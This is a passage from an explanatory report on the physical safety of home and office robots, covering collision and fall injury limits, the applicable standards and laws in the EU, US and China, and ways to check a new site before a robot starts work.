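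The falls afterwards were dangerous even at low speeds. In seven of 14 trials, the child dummy hit the ground hard enough to make a serious head injury more likely than not. ISO's contact limits do not cover falls. A gentle push may not injure a person directly but may still knock over a toddler or someone who uses a walking stick.

Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations predict that a child under 18 kg could suffer concussion from a head impact at only 0.15 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with the physical tests, in which a 1.0 m/s impact produced a very low head-injury score. The simulations' estimate that the risk of skull fracture reaches 5% at about 1.4 m/s seems more plausible.

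A blow to the adult dummy's lower leg at 1.0 m/s carried a 7.7% risk of a broken shin, and the heavy base of a home robot could plausibly hit a leg at that speed. Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that the risk of fracture is about 1.7 times as high for men over 70 and 1.9 times as high for women over 70. Frail people may also suffer injuries that a dummy can't measure, such as the bruises that people taking blood thinners get easily.

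The humanoid that hurt a boy in Xinjiang reportedly kicked him with a force of 100 newtons. If that figure is roughly right, the kick was within ISO's limit of 220 newtons for a brief impact to an adult's abdomen.

### Knives, hot drinks and cupboard doors

The pressure limits assume a fairly blunt surface. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a 2016 safety conference whether a weak robot would still be acceptable if it was handling a knife. A knife can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded arm.

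Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, tested sharper objects by dropping metal wedges, corners and thin sheets onto pigs' dew claws and chicken drumsticks, which stood in for a trapped human hand. Above 1.0 m/s, the corner damaged muscle in the pig specimens with as little as 0.6 kg behind it, and the thin sheet damaged bone with 2.6 kg. The researchers concluded that a robot could probably avoid causing open wounds below 0.5 m/s, or at up to 1.0 m/s if its effective mass was low enough.

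They then checked this with a real robot arm. A screwdriver moving at 0.1 m/s hit the pig specimens 16 times and left eight imprints but no cuts. The edge of a circuit board moving at 0.2 m/s left an imprint in all 13 contacts, also without cutting. These results are encouraging for tools with blunt tips, but a kitchen knife is much sharper and also cuts by sliding, which the drop tests did not reproduce. Pig skin may also be a poor substitute for a child's hand, because it can be thicker than human skin and slaughterhouses toughen it with heat.

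Heat and falling objects need their own limits. Tea at 80 °C scalds someone even if the cup touches them with almost no force, and moving slowly only makes a spill less likely. A 2 kg pan that slips from the gripper at a height of 90 cm hits the floor, or a foot, with about 18 joules of energy. By comparison, the chest limit of 280 newtons corresponds to about 1.6 joules stored in the tissue.

A brief impact can become clamping when furniture stops a person from moving away. A robot may close a drawer on a child's fingers or pin someone's wrist against a worktop. If the arm arrives fast, the contact is both an impact and a clamp. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) shows that engineers can interpret the specification for this case in four ways. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter calculation, which treats the person's body mass as infinite,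 wherever a person might be unable to recoil, and that could be almost everywhere in a crowded kitchen.

DGUV also requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. An adult with one free hand could use the switch after a little practice, but a toddler could not, so a home robot would also have to detect a trapped hand and let go by itself.

### When the robot falls on someone

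A falling robot can far exceed the limits for an arm. If a 30 kg humanoid topples from standing, with its centre of mass 0.85 m above the floor, it releases up to

$$mgh = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.85 \approx 250 \text{ joules}$$

or about 160 times the energy at the chest limit. Most of this would go into the floor and the robot itself, but a small share is enough to hurt someone.

A rough estimate of that share treats the robot as a stiff, uniform pole 1.7 m tall that tips over at its feet. When the top has fallen to 1 m, about the height of a four-year-old, it is moving at 4.5 m/s and strikes like a 10 kg mass. The child dummy's head in Paez-Granados and Billard's tests weighed 2.7 kg. With these values, the two-mass model gives an impact energy of about 22 joules if the head is free to move, and more if the child's body holds it in place. A real robot would bend at the joints and might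 catch itself, so the true figure could be much lower.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 events involving people and humanoid robots into twelve types. The most common type was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 events, followed by a blow from the robot's arm or torso, with 15. These shares are consistent with the physics, but they depend heavily on how the events were collected and can't be used as accident rates.

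Padding reduces the force of a fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 42 kg humanoid covered with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. In a separate test with a 5 kg weight dropped from 1 m, a 6 mm layer of the material cut the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kilonewtons, and a 12 mm layer cut it to 11.2. Unprotected robot joints failed after about 20 drops onto concrete, while padded ones still worked after 40.

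These measurements concern damage to the robot and the floor, and a fall that damages neither may still injure a person. With padding, most of the pressures fell below 10 megapascals, near the lower limit of what the measuring film could detect. Ten megapascals is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, several times the limit for any part of the body. The forces on a person would differ from those on concrete because soft tissue compresses, so a test of a padded humanoid falling onto a child dummy is still needed.

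Robots can also learn to fall more gently. In simulations of more than 5,000 falls, *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force by 68%, partly by having the robot draw in its legs and extend an arm to protect its head. Developers designed this to limit damage to the robot. If a person is beside the robot, the suddenly extended arm could be a new hazard, and it would be best for the robot to fall away from the person.

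### The case for light, soft robots

Reducing a robot's mass lowers the energy of every collision, including those that no sensor predicts. It works without good software or a correct guess about which part of the body is in the way. The two-mass model shows how much an arm gains if its effective mass falls from 15 kg to 3 kg:

| Contact | Permitted speed at 15 kg | Permitted speed at 3 kg |
|---|---|---|
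| Chest, free to recoil (280 N) | 0.54 m/s | 1.06 m/s |
| Chest, at the volunteers' pain threshold (110 N) | 0.21 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil (280 N) | 1.35 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
| Hand, trapped (140 N) | 0.13 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

The lighter arm makes little difference when it hits a free hand, because the hand itself is so light. It helps most when someone is trapped, which is also when they most need protection.

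Covering the robot with a soft pad as stiff as the chest halves the combined stiffness of pad and chest, which raises the permitted speed by a factor of $\sqrt2$, from 0.54 to 0.76 m/s. The pad also spreads the force over more skin. Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations suggest that a rubber cover could reduce the peak acceleration of a child's head by up to 82%. But a pad stops cushioning once it is fully compressed, and it doesn't limit the force of a motor that keeps pressing on a trapped hand.

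The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots, defines a class of weak robots, Class I, whose safety functions can be less reliable than those of other robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the limits for a Class I arm as 10 kg of moving parts, a top speed of 0.25 m/s and a maximum force of 50 newtons. That force is below every clamping limit in the table, even the one for the face. Most mobile robots will fall outside the class because the mass of a moving base counts towards the 10 kg.

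A light arm also loses some of its advantage when it picks something up. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg lifts a 5 kg pot of soup, its effective mass rises to 8 kg, and the speed at which it may hit a person's chest drops from 1.06 to 0.69 m/s. An arm limited to 50 newtons of force could barely lift the pot, which weighs about 49 newtons.

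## Which standards and laws apply in a home or an office?

The same robot comes under different safety documents in a factory, an office and a home, even if its hardware and software stay the same. In a factory, the manufacturer, the company that installs the robot and the employer can all have written duties to keep the risk acceptable. In a home, nearly all of this work falls to the manufacturer, which has never seen the home where the robot will be used. The main international standard for home robots dates from 2014, and its replacement was still awaiting final approval in June 2026.

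Committees of manufacturers, researchers and public bodies write standards, which companies are usually free to ignore. Laws are binding but leave most technical detail to standards. In the European Union, authorities presume that a product built to an officially listed standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that its product meets those requirements. American courts may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

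### From the factory to the kitchen

Suppose a company makes a robot with two arms on a wheeled base and sells it to a factory, an office and a family.

In the factory, the arms come under ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the parts it handles and the surrounding layout. The integrator, the company that fits the robot to its job, assesses the installation's risks. If people may touch the robot while it works, engineers can measure the force and pressure of the likely contacts using a test method that ISO has published separately. According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, the revision also introduced cybersecurity requirements and test methods for its new classes of robot.

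The US counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, combines both ISO parts with a third part for the employer that uses the robot. According to The Robot Report, the first two parts were approved on 21 August 2025 and the third on 7 October. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains that American and Canadian experts wrote the third part because ISO standards do not address user requirements.

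In the United States, the R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots covers the risks of a robot that drives around, which ISO 10218 does not. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2020), under Part 1 the manufacturer documents a "specified operating environment" in which the robot has an acceptable risk. Part 2 covers fitting the robot to a particular application and site. Part 3, which the trade association A3 (2026) published on 23 April 2026, covers the user. It emphasises risk assessment and "management of change" for both the robot's application and its "current operating environment".

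A difference between the environment the manufacturer specified and the one the robot now works in is close to what roboticists call distribution shift. If the factory moves a rack into an aisle or starts a night shift with dimmer lights, someone there should notice and reassess. For a robot with a learned policy, they can do this reliably only if the manufacturer's description covers what the policy is sensitive to, such as lighting, clutter and types of object, as well as the width of the aisles and the slope of the floor.

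For the robot that clears cups from the office's meeting rooms, the industrial documents might still formally apply on a floor closed to the public. They would not apply in the reception area, where the relevant standard is ISO 13482. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. The office robot is probably a mobile servant, although collecting cups is not really personal care. The new edition will fit better because it covers professional as well as personal service, and it has a clause on robots that use lifts.

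The employer still has a legal duty to protect its staff, so it has to consider the robot in its own risk assessment. If a contractor supplies the robot as part of a cleaning service, ISO's published requirements for safety management at organisations that provide services with robots may also help. Companies such as Tau and Gatsby, which send robots to clean people's homes, could use them too.

In the family's home, ISO 13482 applies again, but there is no employer or integrator, so the manufacturer has to make a single risk assessment that covers every home it sells to. According to iTeh's summary in *ISO/TC 299*, the companion report on test methods for ISO 13482 lets the manufacturer use its own risk assessment to decide which tests the robot needs and with what settings. Two careful companies could therefore test similar robots quite differently, and only one of them might account for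 a crawling baby in its tests.

A consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body, lists falls, collisions, navigational errors and incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards of personal care robots. It recommends clear labels, warnings and a detailed manual. A parent can follow a weight limit, but a warning that the robot may make a wrong decision does not tell them what to do differently.

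The IEC is drafting IEC 63682, a standard for household robots. UL 3300 is an American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.

| Document | Where it applies | Latest known status | Main duties fall on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (US: R15.06) | Industrial robots | Published in 2025 | Manufacturer and integrator; in the US version also the user |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots | Part 3 completed the series in 2026 | Manufacturer, integrator and user |
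| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current, due for replacement | Manufacturer |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft, June 2026 | Manufacturer and supplier |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft, June 2026 | Manufacturer |
| IEC 63682 | Indoor household robots | Draft for vote, 2026 | Manufacturer |
| UL 3300 | Service and entertainment robots | Published | Manufacturer |

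All of these are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer makes them compulsory.

The IEC draft belongs to the series of standards for kettles, irons and other domestic appliances. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German version, covers foreseeable hazards to "all persons" from indoor robots, including battery-powered ones. The German period for objections ended on 15 July. BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) appeared in January. The original proposal, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, left out vacuum cleaners, which have their own standard.

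A battery-powered robot that tidies a living room could fall under both the IEC draft and the new ISO 13482, judging by their scopes. Its manufacturer could then have to run two sets of tests, or could choose the easier one. The ISO draft excludes floor-cleaning robots and lawn mowers covered by IEC standards, but it does not exclude household robots with arms.

### If the robot has legs

A wheeled robot can usually make itself safe by cutting the power to its motors, but a humanoid that has to keep its balance would fall over if it did the same. ISO is therefore writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots with "actively controlled stability". It covers only workplaces where public access is excluded or restricted.

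ISO's proposal *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* argues that these robots already work in industrial facilities and that no ISO standard covers them. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial use. The proposal does not explain why a standard for homes should come later. A likely reason is that a committee can agree more easily on rules for workplaces with trained adults and flat floors than on rules for homes with toddlers and stairs.

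Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. Part 1 covers only the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace.

For a humanoid in a home, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The new edition of that standard has clauses on mechanical stability, power failure, stability control and instability after a collision, but they were written for service robots in general, including many that stand safely on four wheels.

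ISO 25785-1 also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a person steers throughout, as Tau's employees do, would probably be excluded even in a factory, though it could still fall on someone.

### What the standards require of learned behaviour

The new ISO 13482 will have a clause on "autonomous decisions and actions". In ISO's 2024 draft, this clause covers design, safeguards, instructions and testing in about one page, while the annex on the performance of safety functions takes up 17. Page counts are a crude measure, but engineers have very little experience in rating a robot's decisions, whereas they have rated brakes for decades.

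The draft builds on an older standard, ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions from performance level a to e. The required level depends partly on whether a person could avoid injury. A toddler can rarely get out of the way, so a robot may need a higher level in a home with toddlers than among adults.

Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a company wanted to let its learned policy act as the safety function and to prove level d by experience alone. By the rule of three, it would need

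$$T \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots working two hours a day would take about four years.

Engineers can calculate a bumper's reliability from its parts, but they can't do this for a learned policy. The easiest way to meet the standard is therefore to keep the policy out of the safety functions and rely on bumpers, speed limits and force limits, but these don't prevent dangers such as a blanket on a heater.

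The draft covers new sites more fully, with clauses on navigation, environmental conditions, sensing the floor and limiting the robot to certain spaces, and an annex with examples of such spaces. A manufacturer could use these to exclude stairs or bathrooms. But the draft assigns its duties to the manufacturer and the supplier, and a family has no equivalent of R15.08-3 for deciding when a new baby or a new kitchen calls for a reassessment.

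The draft refers to older standards with figures on how fast people move and how much space their bodies need. A footnote requires anyone using two of these standards to consider whether the figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". That is sensible, but it leaves each manufacturer to find better figures.

Animals and property may lose some protection. The scope of the 2014 edition includes pets and property "where appropriate", while the scope of the 2024 draft mentions only human safety, as the document's primary concern.

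Another ISO project, ISO 26264-1, will set requirements for the quality, security and privacy of humanoid robot datasets, including those used for training and testing. ISO began a committee ballot on it on 30 June 2026. The standard could push companies to record which kinds of homes, objects and people their data covers, but a good dataset does not prove that a robot behaves safely.

Some household robot standards specify how to test performance but don't cover safety. IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) describes tests for wheeled indoor robots but is "neither concerned with safety nor with performance requirements". A company can report its robot's results, but the standard sets no pass mark. Buyers may easily mistake such a report for a safety certificate.

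### Does ISO 13482 leave out the people?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, argues that the revised standard treats safety too much as a property of the machine. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (May 2026), he points out that robots and people change each other's behaviour. For example, an old man with a walking frame may stop to let the robot pass, but the robot detects an obstacle and stops too. He then steps forward just as it sets off again. Both may have moved slowly and reasonably, and testing the robot alone would reveal no fault.

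Lee acknowledges that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise such hazards, including unpredictable behaviour and incorrect autonomous decisions, but objects that they provide no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise between people and robots. He adds that somebody has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and whose idea of acceptable risk applies. Older people are often the intended users of care robots, but in his view the working groups don't represent them systematically.

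The article's introduction is too sweeping when it states that the update does not set limits or propose test methods. The 2024 draft has a part on testing for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and the companion report describes tests. Lee's own, narrower point is stronger, because a manufacturer can follow a procedure for checking decisions without any agreed standard for which decisions are good enough. The lack of enforcement is a fair criticism of the system but not of the document, since only a law can make a standard binding.

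ISO's committee explains in the draft's introduction that it allowed flexibility because service robots vary so much. Not every hazard applies to every robot, and the same hazard can carry a different risk from one robot to another. A fixed limit that suits a robot carrying laundry could be useless for one that feeds people. The committee also had little data on injuries from impacts. According to the 2014 edition, no complete and internationally recognised data existed at the time. In June 2026, a new ISO project on the body's tolerance of contact was still at its first drafting stage.

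Lee also rejects the usual engineering approach of restricting the robot to conditions in which it is known to be safe. He argues that children, visitors, pets and clutter are the normal state of a home, so a robot that needs standard rooms and healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid. This argument is persuasive for a robot sold as a general housekeeper. But Sunday's laundry robot mostly stays in one place and folds what people bring to it, and households still seem to find it useful. A standard could start with such narrow jobs and require more evidence for each added job.

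Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021) that the 2014 edition also lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, because it implicitly assumes that public spaces present the same hazards as homes and offices. They say public spaces differ in their crowds, their social norms about distance and the people who misbehave towards robots. An office lobby sometimes has all three. The 2024 draft has a clause on people's awareness of robots, but no separate clause on crowds or on people who deliberately block or hit a robot.

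Tests of specific situations may provide part of the answer. ISO has a committee draft on how well service robots travel around people and a new project on soft covers that detect contact. Both concern performance, so they would supply measurements but not set a pass mark for safety.

*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by the Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, examines the risks particular to humanoids and suggests what new standards should cover. It proposes a common way to classify the robots, measurable tests of stability, and guidance on interaction with people. A robot's classification determines which tests apply to it. For example, a robot with a human-shaped torso on a wheeled base won't fall the way one on legs does, though people may expect the same abilities of both. The proposals are not binding, and standards based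 on them would take years.

### European law

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace a directive from 2006. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, design the machine to reduce them, document the result and attach the CE mark. For most machines, the manufacturer can do all this itself.

The Regulation requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. For example, a learned program that detects children and stops the robot's arm might need this assessment, while a learned policy that folds towels would not if a conventional bumper performs the safety function. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stays fixed in the customer's home and changes only when the company sends a new version.

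This gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned programs out of safety functions. It may also discourage a company from adding a useful child detector, or lead the company to describe the detector as a convenience feature that safety does not depend on.

The Regulation requires machines that can evolve and act autonomously to stay within a defined task and space, and to let people correct them at any time. The task is hard to define for a robot that follows almost any spoken request. The manufacturer might define it as "household tidying", but the broader the definition, the less it limits the robot.

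A home robot may not come under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. Authorities would have to decide whether a two-armed robot that can carry a kettle counts as a household appliance. If it does, the same model would legally be an appliance in a home and a machine in a factory. Either way, EU law requires consumer products to be safe.

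The two drafts for home robots reflect this division. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482, work the Commission had formally requested, has an annex that links its clauses to the Machinery Regulation. The IEC draft was developed from the appliance series. Either standard gives manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity only after the final version is published and the EU has listed it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under its rules for products, AI counts as high-risk if it is either a product's safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an independent assessment under laws such as those for machinery. AI that only folds towels, in a robot that relies on a separate bumper for safety, would probably not be covered by these rules either. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date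 for AI in products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either date, the first home robots sold in 2027 would reach customers before the rules applied.

After an accident, the new Product Liability Directive may matter more than the other standards and laws. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult.

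If a robot pushes a glass off a dark kitchen counter and a shard cuts a child, the parents can't work out why the robot's policy misjudged the distance, but the company may have the camera images and the low-light test results. The Directive gives the parents a realistic way to get them. The company could argue that no one should expect a robot to work in the dark. That argument would be stronger if the robot was designed not to start in the dark than if the company had put a warning on page 40 of the manual.

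### US law

In the United States, the responsible agency depends on who is at risk. OSHA protects employees. It has no specific regulation for robots, but it can act against employers who fail in their general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees products for homes. It does not approve home robots before they go on sale, but it can seek a recall if one proves dangerous.

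In an office, OSHA's rules protect employees, such as a receptionist, but not visitors. A visitor hurt by a robot would have to sue the building's operator or the manufacturer. OSHA does not regulate households that employ someone for ordinary housework, so a nanny hurt by a robot is in much the same position as the visitor.

It is harder to tell which laws apply to robot housekeepers that customers hire by the hour. Tau's operators are employees with their own workplace, but the person the robot could injure in the home is a customer. Consumer product law covers articles for personal use in a household, and it is not obvious that this includes a robot that the company keeps and takes away after the visit.

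American agencies are still gathering information on humanoid robots. In November 2026, NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, published eight questions about these robots, including which hazards matter most to workers. It proposed no new rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). The request concerns workers, so the answers may contain little about children or frail people.

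One binding federal measure restricts robots by where they are made. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable security risk. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) reports that new models therefore can't get the authorisation they generally need for import or sale. The measure covers mobile robots, including humanoids, that can collect detailed information about their surroundings. It may keep some robots out of American homes, but it doesn't restrict an American-made robot with the same arms and control policy.

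### Chinese standards

China distinguishes mandatory national standards, marked GB, from recommended ones, marked GB/T. In early 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework of standards for humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", the Chinese industry's term for AI that controls a physical body. The framework covers components, complete robots, applications, safety and ethics. It is mainly a plan for which standards to write, so it does not itself require manufacturers to pass a test. Its effect on homes will depend on whether the later safety standards become mandatory and whether they cover children and bystanders.

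### Updates and incident reports

Sunday updated its laundry robots about once a week during its home trial. At that pace, a company would release more than 600 updates in the 12 years between the first edition of ISO 13482 and its replacement. Rules that apply to a robot only on the day it is sold would not cover most of what it does later.

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures. An office that installs another company's control policy on its robot could take on these duties.

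The manufacturer's own weekly updates would usually fall outside the definition because the manufacturer planned them, so the original risk assessment has to cover them. It can reasonably cover a corrected map or a quieter motor. Covering a new policy that lets the robot open the oven is much harder, since nobody could have assessed in advance what the robot would learn months later. The Regulation requires a log of safety software versions, which the manufacturer must be able to keep for five years after each upload, but the log may not include the policy if it isn't part of a safety function.

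Liability law is stricter. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If a robot worked well for a year and then began dropping pans after an update, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

Incident reporting rules also depend on where the robot is used. American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours and a severe injury within 24 hours. Companies that make or sell consumer products must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. In the EU, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries from consumer products without undue delay.

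The CPSC's rule could cover near misses that workplace records leave out. If a home robot already on sale punched a refrigerator beside its owner, the company might have to report it. The rule would probably not have covered the alleged punch at Figure, because that robot was at the company's own site.

Even if every company met these reporting duties, the public would still not have an injury rate. The CPSC generally has to keep companies' defect reports confidential unless a recall or other action follows, and none of the duties requires manufacturers to publish how many hours their robots have worked.

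## How can an operator check a new site before the robot starts work?

Before a robot starts work at a new site, its operator can compare the site with the robot's stated limits, measure how closely the rooms resemble the training data, and run trials there. The operator is whoever is responsible for the robot at the site, such as the company that delivers it or an office's facilities manager. Comparing limits takes about an hour and can rule a site out. Trials give more direct evidence but are slow, because it takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 95% of the time.

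### Comparing the home with the robot's limits

A robot's operating limits are the places, tasks, objects and people for which its developer has shown that it works. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, a term from automated driving. The driving standard ISO 34503 uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for the conditions at the place where a vehicle will run, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The paper also counts the network connection among a remotely driven vehicle's operating limits, and it makes sense to do the same for a home robot that depends on remote staff.

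The limits below are invented examples for a wheeled robot that clears dishes:

| Feature | Possible limit | What to look for in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Floors | Hard floor or short carpet, sills up to 1.5 cm | Loose rugs, cables, a raised bathroom sill |
| Stairs | None in the robot's area | Open staircases, a sunken living room |
| Lighting | Bright enough to read by | The kitchen in the evening, low sun on a glossy counter |
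| Objects | Dishes up to 2 kg, no knives or hot drinks | Wine glasses, cast-iron pans, medicines left out |
| Residents | Adults who can step aside | Children, pets, walking frames, regular visitors |
| Network | A working connection in every room | Weak signal behind thick walls |

If the home fails a limit, the operator can change the home (for example, by adding a stair gate), keep the robot out of one room, or refuse the delivery. The check works only if the limits are specific, because no home could fail a limit such as "suitable for typical households".

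Sunday, the maker of the laundry robot Memo, has partly done this. According to humanoid.guide, the company counts a chore as solved when the robot does it reliably "within a declared scope, at a stated adaptation cost". For laundry, the evaluation covered nine types of garment, and Sunday used the same model in every home with no extra data or training. A household can therefore tell which clothes to give the robot. An operator also needs limits for the room, such as how much space Memo needs and whether a toddler may be present.

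Hardware specifications are a poor substitute for operating limits. The order page for 1X's *NEO* humanoid lists an arm payload of 18 pounds, or about 8 kg. The arm can hold a full pot of soup, but the policy may still spill it. The page also lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second, several times the contact speeds that the two-mass model permits even for a light arm. An operator would need to know what lower speed the software enforces near people.

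### How familiar does the room look?

A written list can't include every feature that affects a learned policy, because the developers don't know them all. An operator can also compare what the robot will see in the home with what it saw in training. *Mobi-π* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to decide where a robot should stand.

Many policies learn from a robot that stands in one place. On a mobile base, the same policy may start a few centimetres off, with a different view and a different reach. Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding random errors to the robot's position in simulated kitchens. They fitted a curve to the success rate $S$ as the typical error $\sigma$ grew:

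$$S(\sigma) = C_0\,e^{-\gamma\sigma}, \qquad \phi = \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma}$$

Here $\phi$ is the error that halves the success rate, which was only 3.1 cm for turning a stove knob. On that curve, an error of 5 cm leaves about a third of the original success rate ($0.5^{5/3.1} \approx 0.33$).

Mobi-π finds a good place to stand as follows:

1. The robot drives around the room for less than five minutes and takes 1,000 colour and depth images.
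2. A computer spends about 15 minutes building a 3D model from them by Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The model can produce realistic pictures from places where the camera never stood.
3. A search program proposes places to stand and produces the picture that the robot's camera would see from each.
4. The program scores each place by comparing that picture with the opening images of the training demonstrations.
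5. It uses the scores to propose better places, and after about six minutes the robot drives to the best one.

For a position $p$, the score is

$$K(p) = \begin{cases} K_{\text{id}}(p) & \text{if the object is in view and the robot has room to stand} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $K_{\text{id}}$ measures the resemblance to the most similar training images. The result depends heavily on how the program measures resemblance. In a simulated door-closing task, the robot succeeded 62% of the time with detailed features from DINO, a ready-made vision model, and at most 41% with two alternatives. One of these was the policy's own image-processing network, which may ignore differences in viewpoint that nevertheless affect its movements.

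Yang and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot in a mock grocery store. It had to take a bag of crisps from a shelf, lift a pack of paper towels and pour tomatoes from a tray, with ten starting positions for each task. With Mobi-π, it succeeded in 70% of attempts with the crisps, 100% with the paper towels and 80% with the tomatoes. Ten people with a robotics background also drove the robot to wherever they thought the policy would work best. They nearly always parked it sensibly near the object, but the policy succeeded in at most 40% of attempts at any task. A delivery technician who judges a kitchen by eye would probably do no better.

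The robot also collided less often with Mobi-π. None of the 30 attempts ended in a collision, whereas a single policy trained to both drive and handle objects collided in 20 to 70% of attempts, depending on the task. With so few attempts, the true collision rate with Mobi-π could still be nearly 10%, by the rule of three.

Mobi-π picks the best available place but doesn't check whether that place is good enough. An operator could use the same score to do this, and turn down a chore if even the best spot in the kitchen looked unlike the training images. To set a threshold, the developer would first need scores from many homes where the robot had succeeded or failed. A high score would still leave many problems undetected, because the opening image doesn't show whether a cupboard door sticks or a toddler is behind the robot.

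### Practising in a copy of the home

A 3D model of the site can also be used to train and test the robot before it arrives. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues recorded rooms at a university with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each and built virtual copies in another one to two hours. They then gave existing navigation policies extra training in the copies, where the robot had to drive to the spot shown in a photograph.

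In the real world, this training raised the success rate by 20 percentage points for a policy first trained in scans of real homes, and by 40 points for one first trained in artificial scenes. Both gains were measured in one lounge, with ten attempts per policy. The policy first trained in scans went from five successes to seven, which could easily be luck.

*One Scan is Enough* (Yu, Long and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. The team scanned an office, a cottage, a teaching building and two apartments. Each apartment took nine minutes to scan. Their system uses the scan to make a copy of the site, then trains the robot there on generated routes and matching conversational instructions, such as a request for somewhere to sit. Over 200 real trials, this raised the success rate from 25% to 85%, compared with 49% after training on 20 human-driven runs per site. The robot also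 succeeded in 82% of 100 trials in parts of the same buildings that the scan had left out, so it had not just memorised its training routes.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 gained little from extra training in the test rooms. It had already learned from about 100 homes, whereas the navigation policy had learned only from standard simulated datasets. Preparing a robot for each home may matter less as its general training gets broader.

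The copies help with testing navigation, which tolerates much larger errors than handling objects does. Yu and colleagues count a trial as a success if the robot stops within 1.5 metres of its goal, about 50 times the error that halves success with the stove knob. *Habitat-GS* (2026), a simulator built on the same kind of model, can make a robot steer around obstacles but can't simulate the forces when it touches them, because the blobs have no explicit surfaces. Testing in a copy can therefore show that a robot gets lost on the way to the kitchen, but not that it will tip over a glass there.

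An operator also needs some real tests to back up the virtual ones. Chhablani and colleagues found that success in the virtual copies correlated closely with success in the real lounge (0.87 to 0.97), so the copies are good for choosing between policies. The absolute scores are less reliable. The same policy scored 50% in one copy of that lounge and 76% in another made with different software.

### Why 59 trials?

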